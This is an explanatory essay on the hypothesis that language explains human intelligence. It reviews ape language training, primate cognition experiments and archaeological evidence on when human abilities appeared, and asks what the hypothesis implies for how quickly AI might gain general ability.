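# Language as an explanation of human intelligence, and what it implies for the pace of AI

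## What is the claim that language explains human intelligence?

Some linguists, philosophers and psychologists have argued that language is the main reason humans can do so much more than other animals. Humans and chimpanzees descend from an ancestor that lived roughly 6 to 8 million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and the brains of the two species have the same major parts in the same arrangement. Yet only humans have built sciences, cities and courts of law. Since evolution seems to have had too little time to produce a new kind of brain, they infer that some fairly small change had very large effects, and they propose that this change was language.

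It is harder to say exactly what a chimpanzee cannot do. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) asked whether a chimpanzee could learn to tend a fire, which involves gathering wood, keeping it dry, preserving the coals and keeping the flames to a safe size. He also asked his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. People can do this at once. A laboratory chimpanzee is familiar with men, ropes and dustbins, but Dennett did not know whether it could ever combine them in its mind this way. People do so when someone else's words prompt them, and they often use silent words to prompt themselves.

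### Language first, intelligence second

The linguist Derek Bickerton argued in *Language and Human Behavior* (1995, reissued 2016) that language made humans intelligent. He described the human species as "blundering into language and, as a direct result of that, becoming clever". The usual view is that our ancestors became intelligent first and then came up with language. Bickerton thought two widespread and mutually reinforcing beliefs had kept behavioural scientists from seeing that language came first: that language is only a means of communication, and that human intelligence comes from the rapid growth and unusual size of the human brain.

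In a review of the book, John McWhorter (1998) picked out Bickerton's two main reasons. The first is that human ancestors' brains grew enormously over a very long period in which their way of life hardly changed, so brain growth alone does not seem to have produced civilisation. The second is that if human-like intelligence can arise without language, and brings mastery of the world, some other animal should have evolved it by now. McWhorter found the core of the case compelling, but he expected many readers to reject Bickerton's further claim that only humans can think about anything beyond the immediate present.

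The thesis depends on a fairly strict definition of "language". Bees, monkeys and all other social animals signal to one another, so if every signal counted as language, language would not set humans apart and could not explain their success. In the strict sense, language is a learned system of words and rules for combining them into an unlimited number of meanings. Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky (2010) explain in *The Biolinguistic Program* that a sentence can have five words or six but never five and a half, and that no sentence is the longest because a speaker can always build a longer one. Bickerton also stressed that a word can refer to something that is not present, and that a speaker can combine words to assert something about it. He held that these two features make human language different in kind from animal signalling, so that more signalling would never amount to language.

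Chomsky uses the word "language" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. He primarily means an inherited mental organ, comparable to the visual or immune system. English or Japanese develops when a child with that organ grows up among speakers. It is clearer to call what the child learns "language" and the inherited part "the capacity for language".

### The comparison with hardware and software

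People often explain the hypothesis by comparing the brain to a computer. A new program lets the same machine do more, and perhaps language did this for an ape's brain. In this comparison, hardware is what genes build into the brain and software is what the brain learns, so the capacity for language is hardware and English is software. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block examined a broader slogan, common among cognitive scientists, that the whole mind is software, whereas the language hypothesis concerns only the learned part.

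Another philosopher, Andy Clark, argued in *Magic words* (1998) that public language is a tool that affects what people can work out, much as software packages affect the performance of a simple personal computer. He compared it to tools such as slide rules and maps. A slide rule turns a hard multiplication into lining up marks and reading off a number, and a map puts geographical knowledge into a form that suits planning. Lupyan and Bergen go further, describing language as a way of programming minds. In their account, learning a language reorganises a person's concepts over years and brings them into line with those of other speakers. A single word can also pick out the features that matter for a task within a moment, so that somebody who hears "the red ones" attends to colour and ignores shape.

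The comparison is useful because it separates two things that "a better mind" can mean. It also misleads in at least three ways.

Learning a language physically changes the brain. Unlike a computer, which can run a new program on unchanged circuits, a brain stores what it learns by altering the connections between its neurons. So if a scan finds a difference between the brains of a reader and an illiterate person, or of a human and a chimpanzee, that does not by itself show that genes produced the difference.

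Words also affect a brain differently from the way code controls a processor. In *Word, Niche and Super-Niche* (2005), Clark treats words as a kind of sensory input that nudges the brain's fluid activity along reliable paths. People can also generate this input for themselves. He rejects the idea that the brain translates sentences into an inner code and then runs them. His example is a chess player who keeps losing because she brings her queen out too early. Once she notices the habit, a sentence telling her not to do it runs through her head each time she reaches for the piece. With practice she learns strategies that keep the queen back, and she no longer needs the sentence.

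An infant from any human population learns whatever language the people around it speak, and a chimpanzee in the same household does not. Something in the brain's hardware must therefore differ, even if language itself is software. Clark listed as an open question what it is about human brains, or human history, that let language take such a hold. Those who see language as software can still argue that the hardware difference was modest or not specific to language, but they have to accept that there was one.

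### Three versions of the hypothesis

Bickerton's thesis leaves open how language arose and how it made people intelligent. The answers fall into three groups, and much of the argument in this area comes from failing to distinguish them.

In the genetic version of the claim, one or a few mutations produced the capacity for language, and with it human thought. Chomsky is its best-known advocate. He and Berwick suppose that a "slight rewiring of the brain" between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago gave humans Merge, a mental operation that joins two items into a new one, which can itself be joined again. The simplest cause they propose is a minor mutation. Even 100,000 years is less than 2 per cent of the time since the chimpanzee line split off. They think Merge served thought before speech, and observe that most language use is still internal, since people find it very hard to stop talking to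 themselves. A review of their later book *Why Only Us* in The New York Review of Books gives their date as about 80,000 years ago and the place as East Africa.

Strictly, then, the genetic version is about a small change in hardware, so the picture of an old machine with a new program does not fit it very well. But some of its advocates leave room for culture. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), whose co-authors include Berwick and Chomsky, calls the origin of language a single, rapid event. It also suggests that a potential for symbolic thought arose with anatomically modern humans, around 200,000 years ago, and went unused until a cultural stimulus, most plausibly language, released it.

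The cognitive-tool version is that learning a language changes what an individual brain can compute. Dennett and Clark both defend it. Dennett explained it by comparing when different creatures get rid of their bad ideas. In natural selection, the organism with the bad design dies. An animal that learns from reward and punishment can drop a bad action after trying it, if the trial does not kill it. A cleverer animal tries out actions on an inner model of the world and discards the worst before it moves. Humans are the next step up in Dennett's scheme because they add tools designed by other people to the inner model, most importantly words. Words turn a passing thought into an object the thinker can return to, in any order and at any pace. Dennett compared this to high-speed photography, which let scientists study at leisure events that had always gone by too fast.

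On one reading of this version, language leaves the brain's basic machinery unchanged. Wheeler, discussing Clark's earlier work, describes language there as augmenting the brain's own ways of representing and computing without transforming them. Clark still thinks the result is a "genuine discontinuity" between human minds and those of other animals. If he is right, an addition to the brain can produce a very large difference in ability without changing the brain's basic methods, and this is the part of the debate that matters most for AI.

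In the cultural version of the claim, language matters mainly because it lets knowledge accumulate across people and generations. The psychologist Michael Tomasello is an early advocate of the broader idea behind this version. According to Five Books' page on his 1999 book, *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition*, he argued that only a new capacity for social and cultural transmission could have changed human life so much in so short a time. Teaching and imitation keep a technique stable long enough for somebody to improve it. Over many generations, this produces cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that no individual could have invented alone. Language is one product of this capacity and the best means of passing on the others.

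Dennett belongs partly in this group too. He wrote that language in effect joins human brains into one cognitive system, in which each person benefits from the thinking of others. The two versions may both be true, but they differ over where most of the gain comes from.

Writers on more than one side cite Charles Darwin, who held that people cannot carry on a complex train of thought without words, just as they cannot carry on a long calculation without figures or algebra. Bolhuis and colleagues quote this remark in support of Merge. Dennett cites the same view when he argues that people need verbal reminders to keep a long train of thought from wandering off.

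The versions imply different outcomes for a hypothetical child with ordinary human genes who grows up with nobody to learn a language from. If the genetic version is right, the child still has the inner operation and should think in a recognisably human way, even with no conventional means of expressing it. If the cognitive-tool version is right, the child's reasoning should fall short on tasks that a brain cannot do without words. If the cultural version is right, the child mainly loses access to what other people know, and a child who spoke fluently but inherited no body of knowledge would be nearly as badly off.

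### The argument about AI

The human case has become an argument about machines because it looks like an example of general intelligence arriving in a hurry. Alex Zhu, in *How special are human brains among animal brains?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, treats it as one of the background questions for forecasting when machines will reach general intelligence. Are human brains essentially more complex than those of other animals, he asks, or do they do the same things on a larger scale? Written out in full, the argument that starts from language has four premises and a conclusion:

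1. The gap in achievement between humans and other apes is large.
2. The gap opened quickly.
3. The biological change behind it was small.
4. One innovation, language, made the difference.
5. Machines could therefore also gain general ability quickly, once they have the equivalent.

The argument is forceful because it attributes a large human advantage to a small cause. If that advantage required many separate improvements to the brain, engineers might have to match them one at a time, and AI progress would probably be gradual. If it required only one, a machine might be a single step away from a large gain in ability, and nobody watching its earlier progress would expect it.

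"Quickly", however, can mean either the 6 to 8 million years since the common ancestor or the last 100,000 years or less. The premise about speed also supports much of the premise about biology, since a short time leaves little room for genetic change. From this reasoning, Chomsky concludes that the mutation was minor, while Tomasello concludes that the advance was mostly cultural.

The word "equivalent" in the conclusion means something different in each version. In the genetic version, it would be a missing operation, something like a new algorithm, which a researcher might find at any time. In the cognitive-tool version, it would be language itself. Large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, already learn language. In the cultural version, it would be access to the stock of human knowledge, or the ability of many machines to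 build up their own. Dennett complained in 1994 that researchers described even the most ambitious AI systems of the day, such as Allen Newell's Soar, without saying which of their features depended on having learned a natural language. Researchers can study that question experimentally with LLMs.

Each step needs different evidence. The best evidence for the size of the gap comes from experiments that give apes and young children the same problems, because comparing a chimpanzee with an engineer does not separate what a brain can do on its own from what it has learned from a civilisation. To estimate how fast the gap opened, researchers depend on fossils and archaeology. Language leaves no direct trace in either, so they date objects that may accompany it, such as pierced shell beads and engraved plaques.

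To investigate how small the biological change was, geneticists can compare human genomes with those of living apes and Neanderthals, and anatomists can count neurons and measure brain regions across primates.

The claim that language made the difference competes directly with the capacity account, which holds that humans differ from other apes because their brains can hold and process more information in general. To choose between the two, researchers look for ways to study language separately from the rest of the mind. They study deaf people who grew up without a conventional language, adults who lost theirs through brain damage, and brain scans of people reasoning about things other than words. Studies of how groups preserve and improve a technique provide evidence on a separate question, which is whether knowledge handed down by others accounts for the effect.

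The conclusion about machines depends on all of this and also assumes that human evolution is a fair guide to what happens to a system that engineers design and train. The relevant evidence is whether machines' abilities jumped or climbed steadily as they learned from more text, how far those abilities extend beyond language, and whether machines solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps in words.

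## How far apart are human and ape minds?

Toddlers are a fairer match for chimpanzees than adults are, because a two-year-old has a human brain but cannot read and has never been to school. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in two African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The tasks took each participant three to five hours over several days, and none had seen them before.

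Ten tasks concerned the physical world. In these, the child or ape had to track a hidden reward as it moved, pick the larger of two quantities, or work out from a noise where the food was. The other six were social and included following an adult's gaze and copying a solution the experimenter had just demonstrated.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
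| Getting a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding food from a noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The percentages mean little without comparing the children with the apes, since guessing would score a third or a half on some tasks and nothing on others. If humans just had more general intelligence, as the capacity account holds, the children should have led on both halves of the battery, but they led on only one. Herrmann, Tomasello and their colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children then use these to acquire other skills.

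The children had also been talking for about a year. If words by themselves make a brain better at solving problems, that year was not enough to put the children ahead of chimpanzees on the physical tasks as a whole. A defender of the language hypothesis can answer that the benefit takes longer to appear, or comes mostly from what other people tell the child. Talking may also have helped the children with the social tasks. The study cannot separate these possibilities because it had no group of children without language.

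The tie on the physical tasks is also weaker evidence of equal ability than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers matched much older animals while most of their own development was still ahead of them. The children also beat both ape species on all three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore concede that the distinctively human ability might be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

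The battery may also be too coarse to separate species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, by another team, reports a similar result for ravens. If monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees all score about the same, then similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that the two reason alike.

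The gap on the social tasks is much larger, but its cause is unsettled. Human experimenters ran every test, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage, although apes that were bolder around new people and objects did no better on the social tasks. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025), a commentary on work by Kliesch, describes a developmental explanation. A young chimpanzee can soon move about and explore alone, whereas a human baby is alert long before it is mobile and spends months watching its caregivers. On this hypothesis, much of the difference in social attention comes from these different experiences in the first year of life.

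### Apes in language training

A more direct way to test the language hypothesis is to teach an ape a language and see what changes. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home and tried to teach her to speak. After years of effort, she could say about four words, including "mama" and "cup".

Apes have poor control over their voices, so Allen and Beatrix Gardner tried gestures instead. From 1966 they brought up the chimpanzee Washoe among people who used signs from American Sign Language. She learned about 130 signs and sometimes put them together, most famously signing "water" and "bird" at the sight of a swan. Critics pointed out that both water and a bird were in front of her, so she may have been naming each in turn.

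Herbert Terrace hoped to settle the matter with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned about 125 signs. Terrace's team recorded more than 19,000 of Nim's combinations, which at first seemed to follow rules of sign order. Terrace changed his mind when he studied the videotapes, which showed that Nim was often repeating signs his teacher had just made. Nim's average utterance also stayed at between one and two signs, whereas a child's sentences keep getting longer. Nim's longest utterance, at 16 signs, repeated a few signs such as "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". The Gardners replied that drilling Nim with a long succession of teachers was a poor way to bring out language in anyone.

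The best evidence for grammar in an ape comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who worked with Sue Savage-Rumbaugh. He learned his first lexigrams, which are abstract symbols on a keyboard, by watching trainers try to teach them to his adoptive mother. In tests published in 1993, he carried out about 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests, many of which nobody would normally make. A two-year-old girl managed about 66 per cent. Kanzi's own messages were mostly single symbols, though, and his combinations rarely went beyond two or three. The linguist Robert Truswell later examined the requests for two objects joined by "and". Kanzi got only about one in five right, while the girl did about as well as she did overall. Kanzi seems to have understood words, and something about their order, without grouping them into phrases.

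An ape can learn to use even a single word without understanding it when others use it, which would seem strange in a child learning to talk. *Counting as the Chimpanzee Views It* (Boysen, 1992) recounts that chimpanzees in Savage-Rumbaugh's earlier work could press the symbol for an orange to name one, but could not pick out the orange when a person used the same symbol to ask for it. Their trainers had to teach comprehension separately.

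Apes can learn well over a hundred words, but the evidence that they learn rules for combining them is weak. This supports the view that something in human brains makes language learnable. It also means these projects never quite tested the language hypothesis. No ape acquired a language in the strict sense, so nobody could see how having one would affect its intelligence.

### Combinations of calls in the wild

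Apes may do more with their own calls than with human symbols. Linguists distinguish two ways of combining meanings. In trivial compositionality, the meanings add up, so a "French cook" is both French and a cook. In nontrivial compositionality, one word modifies the other, so a "bad cook" is bad at cooking but not necessarily a bad person. Until recently, studies suggested that animals had at most the trivial kind.

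Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for nontrivial compositionality in the calls of wild bonobos. They adapted a linguistic technique that estimates a word's meaning from the words that appear around it. In place of surrounding words, they used what the caller and the group were doing before, during and after each call. Calls made in similar situations sit close together on the resulting map of meanings, so the team could compare the position of a combination with those of its parts. They found four compositional combinations and classed three as nontrivial.

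A month later, *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion* (Girard-Buttoz, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reported on 4,323 recordings from wild chimpanzees. Earlier studies had found at most one way of combining calls to extend meaning in any animal species, and this study found four in chimpanzees. Simon Townsend, who worked on the bonobo study, told Science News that the chimpanzee system was more complex than the bonobo one (*Chimp chatter is a lot more like human language than previously thought*). Girard-Buttoz said he would not be surprised if bonobos turned out to have the same system.

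The main criticism of the bonobo study is about what it counts as a combination of meanings. According to Smithsonian magazine's *There might be something human in the way bonobos communicate*, the cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips thinks signalling between bacteria might meet most of the study's criteria. If so, the criteria are too loose to reveal anything special about apes. Townsend answered in Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* that nontrivial compositionality may well be more widespread than people assumed, but he doubted it would be extensive outside the primates.

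The bonobo team's method doesn't show whether listeners understand the combinations as the researchers do. It avoids the usual test of playing a recording and watching the reaction, which is slow work. An earlier study, *call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzee*, did use playbacks. Chimpanzees give one call when surprised and another when they seem to be recruiting help, and they combined the two when researchers presented them with snakes. More chimpanzees joined the caller after hearing the combination. This is better evidence of meaning than a record of the situations in which calls are made, though it covers only one pair of calls.

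If the 2025 findings hold up, combining meaningful units is much older than the human species. Townsend dates it to at least 7 million years ago in the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*. An advocate of Merge can accept this, because Merge can apply again to its own results, whereas these calls mostly come in pairs. But a mutation would have had to supply less. In a news report that Projeto GAP reposted as *Bonobos use a kind of syntax once thought to be unique*, Berthet herself said that the finding does not mean bonobos have language.

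### Numerals in place of sweets

The experiments that came closest to installing new software on an ape's brain used a few symbols and no grammar. Sarah Boysen taught numbers to three young chimpanzees, Kermit, Darrell and Sheba, in short sessions of 15 to 20 trials a day. They first learned to put one object in each compartment of a tray. Then they learned to match one, two or three sweets to a card with the same number of markers on it. Finally, Boysen replaced the cards with numerals one at a time, waiting until the animals were back to 90 per cent correct before replacing the next.

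In one of her next tasks, a numeral appeared on a screen, and the chimpanzees were supposed to point to whichever of two piles of gumdrops matched it. Instead, they ignored the numeral and pointed to the bigger pile.

Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, tested this weakness experimentally. One chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of food. The experimenter gave that dish to a second chimpanzee and the other dish to the one that had pointed, so the first chimpanzee had to point to the smaller amount to get the larger one. Neither of the two chimpanzees they tested could do this consistently. When numerals replaced the food, however, the chimpanzee that was choosing immediately picked the smaller number and so received the larger reward. The experimenters switched back and forth between food and numerals, so practice alone does not explain the improvement.

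The failure was not due to rivalry with the partner. When Boysen, Berntson and colleagues removed the second animal in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (1996), the chimpanzees still failed on sweets and improved immediately on numerals. In Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson's *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (1999), chimpanzees did about as well when choosing between a numeral and a dish of sweets as when choosing between two numerals.

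Here symbols changed what an existing brain could do, which fits the cognitive-tool version. But the numerals seem to have helped by removing an obstacle. Boysen and Berntson suggested that the chimpanzees may already have learned the rule but been unable to act on it with food in front of them. Some apes also learn to choose the smaller amount without numerals. Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, gave a similar task to 18 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. All the species began by choosing the larger amount. After 30 sessions, six individuals reliably chose the smaller one in every condition, including those with the raisins in plain view. Coloured lids that stood for the amounts made the task easier, but the improvement was gradual.

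Sheba's counting is perhaps more impressive. Boysen hid oranges in two of three places around the laboratory, and Sheba had to visit all three and point to the numeral for the total. She did better than chance in the first session. Boysen then replaced the oranges with numerals, so Sheba might find a 2 in one place and a 1 in another. Although nobody had taught her to add, she chose the right total in 10 of 12 trials on the first day; guessing among the five numerals would have given two or three. Still, she was one animal working with totals of four or less, and Kermit became confused by numerals above 4.

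### Matching one relation to another

The second experiment tests something closer to reasoning. An ape sees two identical shoes and must choose between two identical apples and a mismatched pair, an eraser and a padlock. The apples are correct because they are the same as each other, like the shoes. Apples don't resemble shoes, so the ape has to match the relation within each pair.

David Premack had reported that only language-trained chimpanzees could match relations, such as Sarah, who had learned to use plastic tokens as words. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, then tested three chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens, including numerals, but had no language training. They matched relations as well as Sarah did. The experimenters gave them no feedback on which choices were correct, so they did not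 learn the answers during the test. The chimpanzees seemed to need experience with arbitrary tokens that stood for abstract relations, but they did not need grammar.

In *Perception and judgment of abstract same-different relations by monkeys, apes and children*, Thompson, Rattermann and Oden (2001) compare this with the performance of four infant chimpanzees that had no symbols. After training with only a lock and a cup, the chimpanzees could match any new object to its double. Despite extensive training, they never learned to match relations, but they did notice them. After handling two identical objects, they spent less time on a new identical pair than on a pair that differed. Human babies also notice relations at seven months, long before children can pass the matching task.

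The three psychologists conclude that a symbol makes explicit a relation that the animal already perceives. An ape that has a token for "same" can compare one token with another, which is easier than comparing two relations. Macaques still failed after token training, and they had shown no sign of noticing the relations before it. If they are right, a symbol can only build on abilities the brain already has.

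The evidence that tokens explain the chimpanzees' success is suggestive at best. It comes from a handful of animals. The ones that failed were infants, so age may account for part of the difference. The ones that succeeded had long training from human teachers, which included practice in attending to relations as well as using tokens. No comparison group received the same training without the tokens.

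Animals without symbols have since passed versions of the task. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli cite a study in which three orangutans and a gorilla succeeded. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* describes work by Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson, who gave the task to 29 baboons and concluded that animals can perceive analogies without language. Symbols may therefore help apes with the task, but apes can sometimes succeed without them. A few symbols did not produce the general leap that the argument about AI requires in any of these experiments, although a few symbols are much less than a language.

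### The case for a difference in kind

Charles Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that he was wrong. Penn and his colleagues say that animals are very good at learning relations they can perceive, but only humans reason about the roles that things play in a relation. In "John loves Mary", John and Mary have different roles, and a person can recognise the same structure among people, planets or numbers, even though these look nothing alike.

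They deny that matching pairs of shoes to pairs of apples demonstrates this ability. An animal could pass by comparing how varied the displays are and choosing the closest match. One measure of variety is entropy, which is zero when all the pictures are identical. When all the pictures differ, it is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so 16 pictures have an entropy of 4 bits and two have 1 bit. An animal that relies on entropy should find "different" much harder to recognise with two pictures than with 16, while "same" should be equally easy with either number.

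When Fagot and colleagues cut the number of pictures in the sample from 16 to two, the baboons' performance on "different" trials fell to chance, while their performance on "same" trials held steady. The humans were hardly affected. The study tested only two baboons and two people.

Penn and colleagues also point to how poorly animals transfer what they have learned. In one study, baboons had learned to judge whether objects looked the same and to sort things into food and non-food. They then needed an average of 14,576 more trials to reliably judge whether two objects belonged to the same category. A person who understands "same" in one task can apply it to the next without relearning it.

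Their review makes even Sarah look less remarkable. In 1981 Premack's team reported that she could complete analogies between shapes, such as a large triangle being to a small triangle as a large crescent is to a small one. Later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed and ignoring which ones, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling. She had also judged analogies between everyday objects, such as a key being to a padlock as a tin opener is to a tin, but neither she nor any other animal has repeated that success.

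Penn and colleagues think the gap between human and ape minds is too deep for language or culture to explain. In their view, a new way of representing relations made human language possible, along with human ideas about causes and other minds. If they are right, the language hypothesis reverses cause and effect. The key difference would be in the brain itself, and adding words to an ape's brain would not remove it.

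Bownds (2008) reports in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* that most of the commentators who replied disagreed, and that several cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. One difficulty with the case for a difference in kind is that almost any success by an animal can be explained by some simpler trick, and people use such tricks too. Penn and colleagues acknowledge that variety in a display affects human answers, but reply that most people still distinguish sharply between no variety and some variety.

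Other critics accepted much of the evidence but questioned where the gap comes from. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, noted that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and suggested that animals might do better if they had those experiences. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, was persuaded that animals do not handle roles and rules as humans do, but asked whether external symbol systems, especially language, might produce the difference. Every adult in these experiments had used words since infancy, so comparing them with baboons cannot show whether humans have the advantage before they learn words.

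## Did human abilities appear suddenly?

No single date marks when humans pulled away from other apes. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) compares the sizes of 193 fossil braincases with the dates of the main inventions. Most of the dates in this section come from that paper, and several depend on what one counts.

| Development | Approximate date | Why it is uncertain |
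|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 to 8 million years ago | Geneticists infer it from DNA and assumed mutation rates. Weber's oldest fossil, at 7.3 million years, rules out the later dates if it belongs on the human side. |
| First stone tools | 3.3 million years ago | Very few finds are this old. The more widespread Oldowan tools begin about 2.6 million years ago. |
| Start of rapid brain growth | 2.1 million years ago | The standard error is about 150,000 years, and fossils from this period are scarce. |
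| Control of fire | 1.6 to 1.5 million years ago for occasional use, 300,000 for regular use | Traces of fire survive badly, and natural fires leave similar ones. |
| Prepared-core tools, struck from a stone shaped in advance | 500,000 to 200,000 years ago | Research groups disagree about which stones belong in the category. |
| Earliest *Homo sapiens* | 315,000 years ago | These fossils have modern faces but long, low braincases. Stricter definitions give 230,000 or 150,000. |
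| Ornaments and pigments | 130,000 to 115,000 years ago for ornaments, perhaps 300,000 for pigments | The oldest ornaments are few, and pigments also have practical uses. |
| Figurative art | At least 51,200 years ago | This is the minimum age of a painted pig in Sulawesi, Indonesia, so the painting may be older. |
| Farming | 12,500 years ago | People took it up gradually, and thousands of years later in some regions than in others. |

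Human traits appeared at different times, and human behavior did not all develop with either a large brain or a modern face. Stone tools came about 1.2 million years before brains began to grow quickly. Our species had existed for some 250,000 years before anyone made the oldest known picture of an animal.

### A revolution 50,000 years ago?

Archaeologists used to think that people who looked modern lived much as earlier humans had until roughly 50,000 years ago, when art, ornaments, bone tools and long-distance trade appeared together. Archaeologists call this set of habits behavioural modernity, and Richard Klein attributed it to a mutation that affected the brain. Defenders of the late date say that claims for an earlier one must involve "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects" from sealed and well-layered deposits (quoted in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare).

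Language was often part of the explanation. Scientific American's *Rise of the Modern Mind* recounts how the archaeologist Steven Mithen compared the early human mind to a cathedral whose walled-off compartments held separate abilities for dealing with people, tools and the natural world. In his account, language connected these abilities, so someone could think about people and lions together and carve a figure that was half of each, like one found in a German cave. By contrast, the earlier species *Homo erectus* made much the same symmetrical stone tools for more than a million years.

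Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that archaeologists had paid too much attention to Europe. Change looks abrupt there because modern humans arrived late and brought things that people in Africa had already invented. McBrearty and Brooks listed blades, bone tools, specialised hunting, long-distance trade, pigments and decoration, all of which appear in Africa tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution. These innovations also appear at sites far apart in space and time, whereas a single change in the brain should have produced them together.

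Longa Martínez (2010), in *A critical note on Mcbrearty and Brooks (2000) 'The revolution that wasn’t'*, objected that none of the revolution's defenders had denied that modern behaviour began in Africa. The dispute is therefore about the pace of change, and later work has moved away from both sides. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and found neither a point at which all the modern behaviours appeared together nor a steady build-up across the continent. Innovations appeared in different places at different times and lasted for different periods, with long stretches of little change in between. They conclude that people with similar mental abilities expressed them differently, depending mainly on population size and how well groups were connected.

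The strongest evidence that people can have language without leaving symbolic artefacts comes from recent times. According to *Middle Stone Age symbolic material culture and its significance*, some kinds of symbolic artefact are missing from large regions of Africa until a few thousand years ago. The people of those regions certainly had language by then. If they could talk without leaving such objects behind, so could people 200,000 years ago. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't* reports John Shea's similar finding that East African stone tools from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago vary constantly with local conditions, with no steady accumulation or overall direction.

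Finds announced in 2026 have added detail but have not restored the idea of a single starting point. A team led from the University of Bologna studied fragments of ostrich eggshell from Africa engraved with repeated lines and crossings. Gazeta.ru's *Гравюры на скорлупе страусиных яиц раскрыли неожиданную сторону древних людей* (2026) reports that the engravers held a sharp stone at a consistent angle and pressed evenly, and that similar patterns occur in several layers. This partly meets the demand for patterned objects from layered deposits, but an age of "tens of thousands of years" does not settle when the practice began. In Germany, researchers have analysed rows of crosses and dots on objects about 40,000 years old, including a small mammoth figurine shown in BAJR's *40,000-year-old Aurignacian sequences of intentionally engraved geometric signs revealed* (2026). These signs date from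 after the supposed revolution, so they fit either account.

Archaeology Magazine's *Souvenir Collection May Have Begun 500,000 Years Ago* (2026) reports a much bolder suggestion, that some handaxes from Israel's Sakhnin Valley and other objects were keepsakes. A survey there recorded more than 200 handaxes. The makers of about ten had left a fossil or an odd geological feature in the middle of the tool's face, although such stones are harder to work. This suggests that somebody chose unusual stones on purpose. But the idea that people kept them to preserve memories is untested, according to Anthropology.net's *Stone Age Souvenirs and Memory* (2026).

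### How complicated were the tools?

Beads and paintings are rare, but stone tools survive from almost the whole period. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used these tools to estimate when people began to depend on cumulative culture. They counted the distinct steps, or procedural units, in each method of making a tool.

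They then estimated a baseline for how many steps a toolmaker could manage without inherited knowledge, using the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which inexperienced people tried to chip stone, and experiments with random flaking. This baseline is probably too high, since the inexperienced people had modern human brains and had grown up surrounded by tools.

ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking took 1 to 6 steps between 3.3 and 1.8 million years ago, which is within the baseline. From then until about 600,000 years ago it took 4 to 7 steps, slightly exceeding the baseline at the top end. After that it took 5 to 18. The lower figure barely moved because people continued to make simple tools, but the most elaborate methods took more than twice as many steps as before.

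Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began at least 600,000 years ago. That date is about twice as old as the earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils and may precede the split between our ancestors and those of the Neanderthals. If they are right, some form of language may be much older than our species, or people may have improved their techniques for hundreds of thousands of years by watching and imitating one another. The second explanation would weaken the claim that language started the accumulation of knowledge, though language could still have sped it up.

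Counting steps gives only a rough measure of difficulty, so *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* looks at how steps depend on one another. Striking off a flake the Oldowan way involves four nested levels of action, while the later Acheulean method involves six because the toolmaker must first prepare the surface to be struck. A step can also be difficult because it takes skill. Acheulean handaxes appeared 1.8 to 1.7 million years ago, and Weber notes that untrained modern people struggle to make them. Toolmakers may therefore have depended to some extent on teaching well before the step counts rose, so 600,000 years ago is best read as the latest date by which cumulative culture began.

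### How old is language?

Speech leaves no fossils, and the soft tissues that produce it rot. The oldest writing is only about 5,500 years old. *Information, complexity, and the evolution of Homo sapiens in an uncertain world* (Hoffecker, 2013) reports that researchers have found no reliable sign of language with grammar from before writing in fossils, genes or artefacts.

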